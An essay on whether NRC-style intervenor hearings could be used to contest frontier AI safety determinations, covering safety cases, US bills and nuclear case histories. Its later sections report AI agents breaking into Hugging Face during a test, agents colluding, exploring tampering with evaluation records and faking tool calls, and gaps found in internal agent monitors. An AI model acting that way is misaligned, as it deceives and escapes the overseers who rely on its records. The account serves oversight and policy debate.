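# Nuclear intervenor hearings as a model for contesting AI safety determinations

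## How a contested nuclear licensing hearing works, and how AI safety is decided now

In a contested licensing hearing, people outside a nuclear project challenge the application to build or run it, presenting evidence before judges. In the United States, the hearing takes place within the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors. A resident near the site, an environmental group, a state or a city can ask to join. Those admitted as parties are called intervenors, and each specific objection they raise is called a contention.

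Artificial intelligence has no equivalent procedure. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, regularly make safety determinations, which are decisions that a new model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release. Someone who thinks a determination is wrong can publish a criticism, write to a legislator or talk to the press, but has no forum in which the developer must answer. Parts of the nuclear procedure might fill that gap. Which parts could do so depends on how the procedure works and whether existing AI safety processes include anything it could be applied to.

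### The right to a hearing

The right to request a hearing comes from section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The NRC's *Hearing Opportunities and License Applications*, a web page that lists pending cases, paraphrases section 189 as letting any person "whose interest may be affected" request a hearing when the agency grants, suspends, revokes or amends a licence to hold nuclear materials. The section also applies to reactor licences.

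If nobody with an interest at stake requests a contested hearing, the agency can therefore license a reactor without one. A challenger must be someone the licence could harm, and a general opinion about nuclear power is not enough.

Section 189a also requires the NRC to hold a second kind of hearing, the mandatory hearing, for every construction permit, even if nobody objects. As Lutz and White (2024) explain in *Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*, only the staff, the applicant and the Commission take an active part in it, though the public may watch and send written comments. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) points out that the Act prescribes neither a format nor a purpose for the mandatory hearing, which has left the agency free to shrink it. In July 2024 the Commission voted to drop the oral session and work from written records,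 a change that Lutz and White say should cut the hearing from about four months to eight weeks. A further rule, the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), took effect on 15 May 2026. These changes don't affect the contested hearing, which is the only one of the two where an opponent takes an active part.

### One application, from filing to court

A company that wants to build a power reactor can apply for a construction permit first and an operating licence later, or for a single licence that combines the two. This section follows the two-step route because most reactors were licensed that way. Lutz and White, in a guide for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, put the number at 92 of the 94 commercial reactors running when they wrote it.

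The company files a preliminary safety analysis report, which describes the design, the site, possible accidents and the plans for responding to them. It also files an environmental report and proof that it can pay for construction. The NRC staff, the agency's own engineers and lawyers, first check only that the application is complete, which takes up to 30 days for a construction permit. If anything is missing, they can ask for more material or deny the application. Once the application is complete, they docket it, which means that it enters the agency's public record system and the formal review begins. On 11 September 2023, the NRC docketed Kairos Power's application for Hermes 2, a pair of reactor units proposed for Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The NRC's web page for the case lists the preliminary safety analysis report and the environmental report among its documents.

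The NRC then promptly publishes a notice with a deadline for challenges. When Urenco USA, which runs a uranium enrichment plant in New Mexico, asked to enrich to a higher level, the notice was dated 8 October 2024 and gave challengers 60 days, until 7 December. On the page that lists the notice, the NRC warns that it expects to grant extensions "very rarely" because outsiders have had early warning. That is true of some applications. The November 2025 version of the page already listed a renewal application that the owner of the Cook plant in Michigan intended to file before the end of 2027.

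The staff next review the substance of the application, whether or not anyone objects. They check the safety analysis report against the regulations, send the company written questions, sometimes audit documents that the company has not filed, and publish their conclusions in a safety evaluation report. They look for "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. They also examine environmental effects and the company's finances. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts appointed by the Commission, then reviews the company's and the staff's work and reports publicly. These staff and committee reviews are the main safety check on a reactor, and outsiders are not parties to them.

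To become a party, the outsider files a petition to intervene. The petition must show how the project could affect the petitioner's interests and state the contentions the petitioner wants heard, on safety, security or the environment. It goes to an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of three that usually consists of a lawyer, who chairs it, and two technical judges. The board decides whether the petitioner has standing (an interest that the decision could harm) and whether each contention is specific and well enough supported to deserve a hearing. If every contention fails, there is no contested hearing and the staff's review continues. The NRC's *Agency Rules of Practice and Procedure* allows immediate appeals against these rulings, so the parties can take a dispute over admission to the Commission before anyone has testified on the contentions themselves.

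Under the same code, a case is also contested while a petition is still pending, or when the staff and the applicant disagree over the licence or its terms. The staff may be a party to the hearing and need not side with the applicant.

After admission, the parties hand over relevant documents, but an intervenor gets less than it would in a civil lawsuit. Most licensing hearings use the agency's simplified procedures, where the section of the code on documents has carried the heading "Hearing file; prohibition on discovery". Depositions and written interrogatories belong to the formal procedures, which the agency uses much less. The hearing file was a collection of documents that the staff had to assemble for the parties. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a law firm's summary of the new rule, reports that the NRC abolished the hearing file in November 2026 and wrote into the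 code the common practice of leaving out non-public drafts and certain internal communications. An intervenor therefore builds a case largely from what the applicant has put on the docket, read with the help of an expert. Some of the docket is also closed to the public, and the NRC withheld five of the eight enclosures to Urenco's application.

The parties then submit written testimony, mostly from expert witnesses. An oral session may follow, in which the three board members question experts about technical details such as an engineer's assumptions. Lutz and White note that traditional cross-examination is rare and that a hearing can consist mainly of written submissions with a few oral statements. When the record is complete, the board makes findings of fact, applies the law and issues what the code calls an initial decision.

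That decision settles only the admitted contentions. The staff and the Commission decide everything else about the reactor. A party that loses can appeal to the Commission, a body of up to five members who act as appellate judges in this role. Because the agency's staff may be a litigant in a case that the agency's heads hear on appeal, the code has rules on separation of functions and on private contact with decision-makers. The lawyers who advise the Commission on an appeal are also not the ones who represented the staff in the hearing. According to Lutz and White, the Commission votes on the licence itself at the end, when it has the safety evaluation, the environmental review and the outcome of any hearing. It may approve, approve with conditions or refuse. A party still dissatisfied can take the final order to a federal court of appeals, which reviews the agency's decision but does not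 decide the engineering questions anew.

When Lutz and White wrote, contested hearings came after the staff had finished their reviews. Under the new rule, which covers cases that the NRC announces from 3 December 2026, the hearing starts as soon as practicable after the board admits a contention. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) quotes the agency's general counsel, Matt Pociask, saying the hearing will end no later than the staff's technical review. Intervenors used to be able to read the staff's finished evaluation before testifying, and may now have to argue without it. But the staff will learn of any flaw that comes out in the hearing before they finish their review, when it is easier to act on.

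### How a developer decides that a model is safe enough

A frontier developer starts from its own safety framework, a company-wide policy that names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them, and lists the extra protections the company will add if a model crosses one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) counted sixteen companies that had committed to publishing a framework and four that had done so. When a new model is ready, or nearly ready, the developer tests it against the thresholds, interprets the results, and decides whether to go ahead. It reports all this in a system card, which accompanies the model, or in a separate risk report.

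Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gives an example of such a determination. The company's framework has two successive thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as past the first but short of the second. Anthropic itself set the thresholds, judged the model against them, published the result, and decided to release the model.

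The two halves of that finding need different support. A model past CB-1 has a dangerous capability, so the case for releasing it has to rest on safeguards, such as access limits or monitoring of user requests. Placing the model short of CB-2 is a claim about what it cannot do, and that claim is only as good as the tests, because a model that fails a badly designed test may still have the skill. A critic would challenge the first half by finding a way around the safeguards, and the second by showing that better prompting, better tools or a little more training raises the model's score. In a nuclear case these would be separate contentions, and one could succeed while the other failed.

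A developer can set out such reasoning in full in a safety case. Buhl and colleagues use the term for a document in which the developer argues step by step, and backs each step with evidence, that a system is safe enough to be used in a particular way and setting. They divide it into four components:

- The objectives say what "safe enough" means. In their worked sketch, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million.
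- The arguments are a hierarchy of claims which, if all of them are true, imply that the system meets the objectives. The sketch uses an "inability argument": the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried.
- The evidence backs the individual claims. It includes evaluation results with the scripts that produced them, reports from external testers and consultations with experts on where the danger lines should lie.
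- The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds. The sketch allows for one year of improvement in prompting and surrounding software, plus some further training, after which the developer must write a new case.

They offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that a real case built this way would be sound. The one-in-ten-million figure in particular would be hard to demonstrate.

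Two features of this definition matter to anyone contesting a determination. First, a safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, so the developer carries the burden of persuasion. Second, Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case must show that the developer followed its own framework and also justify that framework, by explaining why a model below the chosen thresholds poses no unacceptable risk. For Opus 5.5, this would mean explaining why CB-2 is set where it is, as well as arguing that the model falls short of it. A list of test results can't replace these arguments, because someone still has to explain why the results are sufficient.

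Safety cases came from the energy, petrochemical and transport industries. Companies there had traditionally shown that their designs followed set rules, but after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, people in those industries began to doubt that following rules made anyone think hard about safety. Critics of safety cases say they can give false assurance, since an adequate one is difficult to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. They also say that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous future models. A safety case therefore doesn't show that a model is safe, though it helps readers see which parts of the developer's argument to challenge.

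In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes a safety case, somebody reviews it, and a decision-maker uses it. They would prefer the reviewer to be an independent third party, but they note that it can also be internal, and the decision-maker can be the company's own board. A reactor application passes through roughly the same stages, but the reviewers and decision-makers work for the government. The contested hearing then adds a participant who wants the argument to fail. A frontier AI developer can complete all three stages internally, and none of them includes an opponent.

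### A licence for the reactor, none for the model

Every step of the nuclear process depends on the legal rule that nobody may build or run a power reactor without the NRC's permission. Because the company has to apply and the agency has to decide, intervenors have an application to read, a decision to contest and, later, an order for a court to review. A frontier model in the United States needs no such permission. When Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 between two thresholds, it filed no application, and no official had to agree. If Congress copied section 189a word for word into an AI statute, the right to a hearing would have no effect, because no agency grants, suspends, revokes or amends a licence for a model.

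This could change, and many proposals appeared in the last months of 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, with AI high among voters' concerns, but that it is still unclear what any legislation will look like. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for requiring risk frameworks at frontier developers, but says divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The proposals vary widely in how closely they resemble a licence.

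The closest proposal to nuclear licensing is Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), AI companies would need a public charter, renewed every ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. That approval would be an official decision about a particular model, much like a construction permit for a particular reactor. The Act is a published framework that Jayapal has not yet introduced as a bill.

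Other proposals would let the government stop a model without first having to approve it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a draft from Senate negotiators that pairs a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the narrow power it would give the government to stop a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. This would bring a contested safety question before a judge,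 which does not happen now, but an outsider could not start the case.

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power. It was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents outside structured testing. That breach began inside an internal test with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill apparently would not have covered the event that prompted it. It would also not cover any determination that a model is safe enough for use inside the company.

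Nuclear law has a counterpart to these stopping powers, separate from the licensing hearing. A different subpart of the NRC's code covers modifying, suspending and revoking existing licences, and it includes a section on requests that the agency do so. Someone who makes such a request is asking the government to act against a plant that already has permission to run. Under Anthropic's draft or the Kill Switch Act, anyone challenging a frontier model would be in the same position. The model would be lawful until an official acted, and until then there would be no decision to contest.

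## Four views on giving outsiders a hearing

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to copy the NRC hearing for frontier AI. The decades-old debate over reactor hearings and the newer one over who should check AI developers have mostly stayed separate. State attorneys general and groups that intervene in licensing cases want outsiders to have a right to object and to get an answer. Industry lawyers and nuclear reformers think hearings add too little safety to justify their cost, and opponents of AI licensing make a similar complaint about requiring permission in advance. Anti-nuclear groups distrust the NRC itself, which implies that a hearing before it protects nobody. The fourth view, held by some AI researchers, is that expert inspectors inside the developer would do more good than any litigant.

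Only the case for inspectors and the case against prior permission come from people writing about AI. The rest is almost entirely about reactors, and its proponents haven't applied it to AI.

### A right to object and to get an answer

In *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), the attorneys general of Illinois, California and nine other states opposed an NRC proposal that would let companies build more of a reactor before they need a permit. The proposal, which is separate from the new hearing rule, narrows the legal definition of "construction" and leaves applicants to determine which parts of the plant it excludes. The attorneys general expect companies to build as much as they can before the public hears of the project. By then the company has committed its money to one site, and a neighbour's objection can change little. They cite the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where NRC inspectors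 found that early concrete work did not match the standard design, and redoing it contributed significantly to years of delay.

A frontier AI developer already has the freedom that the proposal would give reactor companies. It classifies its model using thresholds it set itself, and by the time it publishes the result, it has paid for the training and is ready to release the model.

There is also reason to distrust even an honest author's judgment of their own argument. Someone who has spent months building a safety case tends to look for evidence that supports it and to read ambiguous results as good ones, which psychologists call confirmation bias. If a model does badly on a test of dangerous skills, the developer's team has the answer it hoped for and a launch to prepare. It has little reason to run the test again with better prompts, while an opponent has a strong reason to do so. Buhl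 and colleagues would prefer an independent reviewer, which would help, but a reviewer whom the developer picks and pays may still stop testing sooner than an opponent would.

Some outsiders want an answer as well as a chance to speak. The attorneys general quote a federal appeals court's reasons for making agencies take public comments: they expose a rule to many points of view, they are fair to the people it affects, and they put evidence on the record for a court to use later. The court was discussing regulations, but its reasons apply to a licence too, since residents may know things about a site that the applicant has missed. Comments can also go unanswered. In *Comments by Beyond Nuclear, Inc., Nuclear Information and Resource Service* (2026), those two organisations and eleven others complain that the Department of Energy took comments for 30 days on exempting advanced reactors from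 environmental review, without intending to respond. An intervenor with an admitted contention is better placed, because the licensing board has to decide it.

Many of the thirteen groups have intervened in reactor cases or plan to. Friends of the Earth says it does so regularly, and Citizens Awareness Network has intervened over the cleanup of two closed New England plants. Another member, Uranium Watch, describes a case without such a process. The Department of Energy had placed a Valar Atomics test reactor about 135 miles from the group's base in Moab, Utah, and the group could not learn from news reports who was responsible for the site or how anyone would protect the people nearby.

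Writers on procedural justice ask whether a process treats people fairly, apart from whether it reaches the right answer. In *Just Nuclear*, Righetti, Lewis and colleagues judge American reactor licensing by its transparency, public participation and accountability, using TerraPower's Natrium reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, as their example. The Department of Energy funded their research. The researchers call the process imperfect and find nothing in it aimed specifically at the risk that new plants will burden communities that are already disadvantaged. But they find many opportunities for the public to take part, and they think the split between federal and state authority gives more influence to people with more at stake. They contrast Kemmerer with Chicago Pile 1, the first reactor, which scientists built in secret in 1942 under a university sports field in one of America's largest cities.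 A developer's decision to start using a new AI model internally looks more like the Chicago case.

People can hold this view and still support nuclear power. Illinois gets over half its electricity from its 11 reactors, and in the joint comments it supports building more. The nearest equivalent on AI comes from the consumer group Public Citizen, whose *AI Companies Are Recklessly Racing Toward a Cybersecurity Crisis* calls for rigorous testing and independent review before a model reaches the public. That review would check the developer's argument but would not let members of the public contest it.

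### Too much time and money for the safety gained

In 1955 a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, feared that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation." Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) quote the remark in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a history of nuclear reform. They regard nuclear power as clean and reliable, and anyone who agrees has to count a delayed reactor as a loss to the public as well as to its owner.

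*NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, calls the contested hearing one of the most complex and time-consuming parts of nuclear licensing. It says that parties have at times fought long cases over issues with little bearing on safety or the environment. The NRC overhauled the procedure in 2004, but in Orrick's view this did not fix these problems.

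The complaint rests on the point that NRC staff review every application anyway, so a hearing can only add what they would have missed, while the applicant waits and pays its lawyers whether or not anyone finds a fault. Hearings also take up staff time, which the agency is short of. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports unusually high staff losses, including some of the most experienced people, and a White House budget that would cut nearly 200 more jobs. An intervenor could argue that these losses make hearings more useful, since a smaller staff is likely to miss more.

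The NRC estimates that its March 2026 proposal to speed up hearings, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), would save the agency and the parties $51.7 million over five years, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC looks to streamline hearing timelines under new rule* (2026). That is about $10 million a year, a small sum beside the price of a power reactor. Time matters more to applicants, who need to know when a decision will come so they can plan and raise finance. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 sets deadlines for certain applications, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The NRC must finish its review within 18 months of docketing, any hearing within two years and the final decision within 25 months. A hearing that began only after an 18-month review would have to finish within six months. In the past, hearings often took years, according to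 Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

Few of these critics want to abolish the contested hearing. Longstreth and colleagues would end only the mandatory hearing, which takes place even when nobody objects, and they warn that sweeping changes could cost nuclear power the public's confidence. Pillsbury supports faster hearings but told the NRC that its draft might have counterproductive results. So did the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants more advanced reactors. In *NRC Should Streamline Adjudications, not Shift the Burden*, it objected to a plan to make the parties argue the full merits of a contention before the board had decided whether to admit it. National Law Review reports that the NRC dropped that plan from the final rule. The Breakthrough Institute had also wanted to keep a requirement that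 organisations appear through a lawyer, but the NRC dropped it.

Opponents of AI licensing are less willing to compromise. In *Certified Uncertain*, an essay for the Committee for Justice, a Washington advocacy group, Depp argues that the government should never decide which general-purpose models may enter the market. His main reason is that no finite set of tests can show how a model will behave with every user, tool and later update. People will learn much about its safety only by using it in hospitals, banks and other places that no laboratory can imitate, so in his view an official who approves a model in advance is guessing. He adds that licensing would suit the largest developers, which can spread the cost of compliance over billions of dollars in revenue, and that after something had gone wrong, a company could defend itself before a jury by citing its certificate.

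Depp argues against requiring prior permission. He doesn't discuss hearings, but his argument rules out licensing hearings because they need a licence to contest. He does want people to challenge developers. In his scheme, a developer publishes an assurance case, much like the safety case that Buhl and colleagues describe, and the developer's customers, auditors, insurers and business partners challenge it, using contracts and premiums to bargain. Someone who buys nothing from the developer would have to wait for an injury and then sue.

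### Too closed to protect anyone

Beyond Nuclear, which wants to phase out nuclear power, calls the NRC the "Nuclear Rubberstamp Commission". *NRC's "Nuclear Rubberstamp Commission" Rule* attacks a plan to let applicants reuse data and analysis from reactors that the Department of Energy or the military has already authorised. The NRC finalised the plan in October 2026.

The charge depends on the history of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Critics said it could not do both. Longstreth and colleagues, who are friendly to the industry, tell the story of Fermi 1, a new type of reactor planned about 30 miles from Detroit. In 1956 the commission's chair told Congress that he had promised to attend the groundbreaking, although his agency had not finished its review. The commission then granted the permit, even though its own safety advisers had found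 that they had too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. Some of the fuel later melted, without releasing radiation. In 1974 Congress gave regulation to the new NRC and promotion to another agency, whose work later passed to the Department of Energy.

Anti-nuclear groups say the October rule undoes this separation, because the NRC will rely on the judgment of a department that exists partly to promote reactors. Common Dreams' *Are Trump's nuclear plans illegal?* carries their statement, in which Tim Judson of the Nuclear Information and Resource Service calls the scheme a "regulatory tunnel" around the NRC's safety rules. The NRC rejects the charge. FedScoop reports that the agency added a passage to the rule confirming that safety standards stay the same, and promises to review each application independently.

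These complaints are about the agency, and several of the groups still use its hearings. The argument against copying the hearing has to be inferred from them. If the agency has already made up its mind, a hearing inside the agency lets objectors speak and lets the agency cite the hearing afterwards, but it doesn't change the result.

An example from the state attorneys general fits this reading. In 2015 the NRC was deciding whether to renew the licences of two reactors at Indian Point in New York. Residents gave the licensing board evidence that poverty and language barriers would hinder an evacuation. The attorneys general say the NRC nevertheless relied on a general environmental statement from 1996, which had not examined those conditions at individual sites.

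Challengers who are refused a hearing are worse off. Fasken Land and Minerals, a Texas oil and gas company, tried to intervene against a nuclear waste storage site in West Texas, but the NRC refused to admit it. When Fasken and the state of Texas challenged the licence in court, the Supreme Court ruled against them by six to three. Dykema's *Decision Alert* summarises the holding in *NRC v. Texas* as allowing only the applicant and admitted intervenors to challenge a licensing decision, so a rejected challenger can contest only the rejection. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, thought that taking part in the public comment process should be enough to bring a challenge. Under the majority's rule, an agency can largely determine who may challenge its licensing decisions in court by choosing whom to admit as intervenors.

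On this argument, an AI developer will have trained the model, chosen the tests and run them before any outsider appears. If an agency then held a hearing that turned most challengers away and kept the test records from the rest, the release would go ahead and the developer could say that its critics had had a chance to object. Depp worries about government certificates for much the same reason, although he wants less government and the anti-nuclear groups want more.

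### Inspectors instead of litigants

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers host embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get the kind of access to systems, staff and documents that an employee has. Most independent evaluators have tested models by sending them prompts through an external interface before release. They learn little from this about how the developer uses the model internally, such as what its AI agents have permission to do or whether anybody notices when they misbehave.

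They can point to a result from March 2026, when one employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Someone with only Anthropic's public documents would have had nothing to plead, because an intervenor has to say at the start what is wrong, and the board then hears only that. An evaluator inside the company can notice something odd and ask the engineer about it the next day.

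Because a developer's models and safeguards keep changing, Charnock and colleagues also recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators, though no law requires them to.

Supporters of inspection also have a nuclear precedent. Charnock and colleagues cite the NRC's power to inspect plants on site. According to Longstreth and colleagues, the agency came to rely on that power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It began stationing two resident inspectors at every plant and shifted its main effort from licensing reactors to monitoring their operation. A presidential commission had criticised it for focusing on licensing at the expense of safety. Someone drawing lessons from the nuclear industry could reasonably conclude that inspection is the part worth copying.

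Charnock and colleagues compare embedded assessment with external testing. Comparing it with litigation extends their argument. They also acknowledge a difficulty with embedded assessment. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, worked at OpenAI for six days to find out how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They could not query the main model involved or reach some of the infrastructure data. Depp cites this as evidence that even intensive scrutiny gives only provisional answers, while Charnock and colleagues cite it as a reason to arrange better access before the next incident. Both readings are fair, since six days with partial access can't show what a permanent team would find.

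### Does an intelligent adversary spoil the comparison?

Some AI safety researchers think nuclear power is the wrong place to look for lessons. A reactor is a complicated machine, but engineers understand its parts fairly well and can test them one at a time. Its designers mostly worry about how often the parts will fail and whether several failures could combine. They don't have to worry that a part will deliberately mislead an inspector.

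The AI risks that developers most want to rule out involve an adversary working against the safeguards, such as a person trying to get a weapon design out of the model, or the model itself pursuing an aim that its developer didn't intend. An estimate of how often a safeguard fails by chance is not much use against an adversary who looks for the case where it fails. Engineers also can't test the model piece by piece, because most of the danger lies in one large component whose workings nobody fully understands. Researchers have tried to adapt safety cases to adversarial threats, but those methods remain experimental.

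The July incident at OpenAI shows what this can do to the evidence. According to Depp's account of the investigators' report, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone in a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, and some looked into altering the records that the evaluators would inspect. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, the investigators found successfully faked tool calls, which are records of actions that an agent had supposedly taken with its software tools. The investigators also had to use other AI agents to read much of the material, and those agents were sometimes unreliable. A licensing board decides on a written record, and in a hearing about an AI system, the system may have written part of that record, which can't happen with a reactor.

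This is a good objection to borrowing nuclear methods of proof. It is much harder to show that a system meets a target such as Buhl and colleagues' one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a disaster if the system may act differently when it recognises a test. Approval that lasts for years looks risky for the same reason. The objection has less force against borrowing the hearing procedure. Nuclear intervenors can already raise security contentions about people who might attack a plant, though the plant itself is never the attacker. And if a model might mislead its testers, it helps to have someone at the hearing whose job is to ask whether it did. Some researchers accept that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for an adversarial AI, and see this as a reason to hold such a system back. If a critic could put that argument to a judge, the developer would have to answer it.

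### Where the four part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much a person's right to a reply matters when the reply changes nothing, and the rest is about facts that someone can check.

If intervenors have exposed serious defects that the NRC staff missed, the objections that hearings cost too much and that their results are fixed in advance are both much weaker. If intervenors have mostly caused delay, the money seems better spent on inspectors.

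Distance can help decide who may sue over a reactor, because a reactor has neighbours. But an AI model that anyone can reach over the internet could harm a person anywhere, so a test based on distance would allow either nobody or everybody to sue.

A board will reject a vague objection, and outsiders who have never seen the test records will struggle to write a precise one. But developers have real secrets to protect, and some of the evidence could help an attacker.

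A right to intervene is of little use to someone who can't afford an expert witness, but a developer that funds its own challengers may expect some influence over them.

Anti-nuclear groups doubt that an agency's own judges can be independent of it, and Depp doubts that any official knows enough to decide.

The NRC now hopes to finish most contested hearings in about a year. Even at that pace, an AI developer may have replaced its model before the board could rule, whereas a reactor may run for decades after its hearing.

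## What nuclear hearings found, missed and cost

Defenders of contested hearings and people who want to shorten them disagree partly about whether intervenors have exposed serious defects that the NRC staff missed. The best-known cases date from the 1980s, when utilities were finishing reactors they had started a decade earlier and needed operating licences. Intervenors in these cases discovered little themselves, but they made companies answer for defects that others had already found.

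### Byron, where a board refused a licence

Two local groups, the Rockford League of Women Voters and DAARE/SAFE, opposed Commonwealth Edison's application to run the Byron nuclear plant, about seventeen miles southwest of Rockford, Illinois. They challenged, among other things, the plant's quality assurance, the system of inspections and records a builder uses to show that welds, cables and pipe supports match the design. Nobody can check most of that work by looking at a finished reactor, so if the inspectors were badly trained, the records are weak evidence that the plant was built as designed.

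The groups nearly lost the quality assurance issue before any witness testified. The licensing board dismissed the League from the case in 1981, and the League got back in only on appeal. Edison and the NRC staff both asked the board to reject DAARE/SAFE's objection without a hearing. The board did, and in September 1982 DAARE/SAFE asked it to reconsider, saying it had overlooked part of the group's filing. That November, Commonwealth Edison (1982) tried to get the League's objections dismissed too, arguing that the board had already decided the underlying issues. Quality assurance stayed in the case, and the board heard evidence on it in 1983.

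The main doubts concerned two contractors, Hatfield Electric and Hunter. In July 1983 the board ordered the parties to present evidence on the agency's unfinished inspections and investigations of Hatfield. According to NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1983), the staff asked instead to explain these matters to the board alone in a closed session. Commonwealth Edison's *Applicant's Additional Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* has a section on a closed meeting between the board and the agency's investigators. Other sections cover evidence from the reopened hearing, including how Hatfield trained, tested and certified an inspector named John Hughes.

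On 13 January 1984 the board refused Byron's licence, apparently the first time a board had refused one to a plant so close to running. According to a staff filing from that September (NRC, 1984), Edison won seven of the eight issues but failed to meet its burden of proof on quality assurance. The board found that Edison had failed to show the plant's wiring was safe, but did not find that it was unsafe.

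The NRC's own inspectors had found the original problem, though its lawyers tried to keep the subject out of the hearing. In 1984 NRC staff testified that Edison's reinspection programme, in which the company rechecked its contractors' work, was a response to a violation that an NRC inspection had recorded in 1982. In a statement that the NRC transcribed, the League claimed only that its lawyer, Jane Whicher, had brought the board deficiencies "that would not have been litigated otherwise".

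Edison appealed, and in May 1984 an NRC appeal board sent the case back for more evidence on quality assurance. The licensing board heard testimony on the reinspection and on 16 October ruled for Edison, a decision the Rockford League of Women Voters and DAARE/SAFE attacked in their *Intervenors' Supplemental Brief on Appeal*. On 31 October the NRC licensed Edison to load fuel in the first reactor and run it at up to 5% of full power.

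The refusal had stood for nine months, though how much of that was delay depends on when the reactor would otherwise have been ready for fuel. The benefit was that Edison had to defend its reinspection under questioning, before the judges who had turned the company down.

### What insiders found

Comanche Peak, in Texas, is a stronger case for hearings. The intervenor, a small group called the Citizens Association for Sound Energy, got its best evidence from Mark Walsh and Jack Doyle, two engineers who had worked on the plant and said that many of its pipe supports were badly designed. By most accounts the NRC staff were much less worried. In December 1983 the licensing board ruled that the company had not shown that its system for checking designs worked. The company then re-examined the plant and modified a large number of supports. The group settled in 1988, in return for money and a seat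 on a safety review committee, and the first reactor got its licence in 1990.

Here the regulator does seem to have nearly passed over a real problem. But the engineers had found it, and the group gave them a place to testify where the company had to reply.

Years of litigation over the Diablo Canyon plant in California missed an error in its earthquake calculations. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, had been fighting the plant since 1973, and much of the argument was about earthquakes because there is a fault a few miles offshore. Experts disputed how hard the ground might shake and whether the plant could withstand it. In September 1981 the NRC issued the plant's first licence, for low-power tests. Days later, an engineer at Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) noticed that the company had calculated the earthquake loads on some equipment from the wrong drawing. Parts of the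 two reactor units are mirror images, and someone had used one unit's diagram for the other.

The NRC suspended the low-power licence that November. An independent review of the design found more errors, which PG&E had to correct. The NRC reinstated the licence in April 1984.

The intervenors, the staff and the advisory committee had scrutinized PG&E's assumptions about earthquakes, but to catch this mistake someone had to compare a drawing with the building. A hearing tests the argument in an application, and that argument can be sound even when its numbers are for a different reactor.

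Quality failures were common enough by then that Congress asked the NRC to find out why they kept happening. The NRC's study found that they happened mainly because utility managers could not control their projects, according to the abstract reproduced on a citizens' group's website (TMIA, *NUREG-1055 1984 Report to Congress on Quality Assurance*). Hearings are reasonably good at exposing this weakness, because managers who don't know what their contractors did have trouble explaining it to a judge.

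### Shoreham, and how much delay to blame on hearings

Critics of hearings can point to Shoreham, on Long Island, which the Long Island Lighting Company began building in 1973. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that people could not evacuate the area safely after an accident. The county refused to help plan for an evacuation and opposed the licence, and New York State later took the same side. The parties litigated emergency plans for years, and they also fought over the backup diesel generators after a crankshaft broke during a test in 1983. An NRC licensing board ruled on low-power operation on 29 October 1984. The NRC granted a full-power licence in 1989, but the company had already agreed with the state to close the plant, which never entered commercial service.

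The hearing was only one cause of all this. The broken crankshaft was a real defect, and a test found it. The county's refusal would have been a problem even without a hearing, because the company needed a believable emergency plan and the county ran the police. Without the hearing, though, the company might have spent fewer years arguing with the county before judges.

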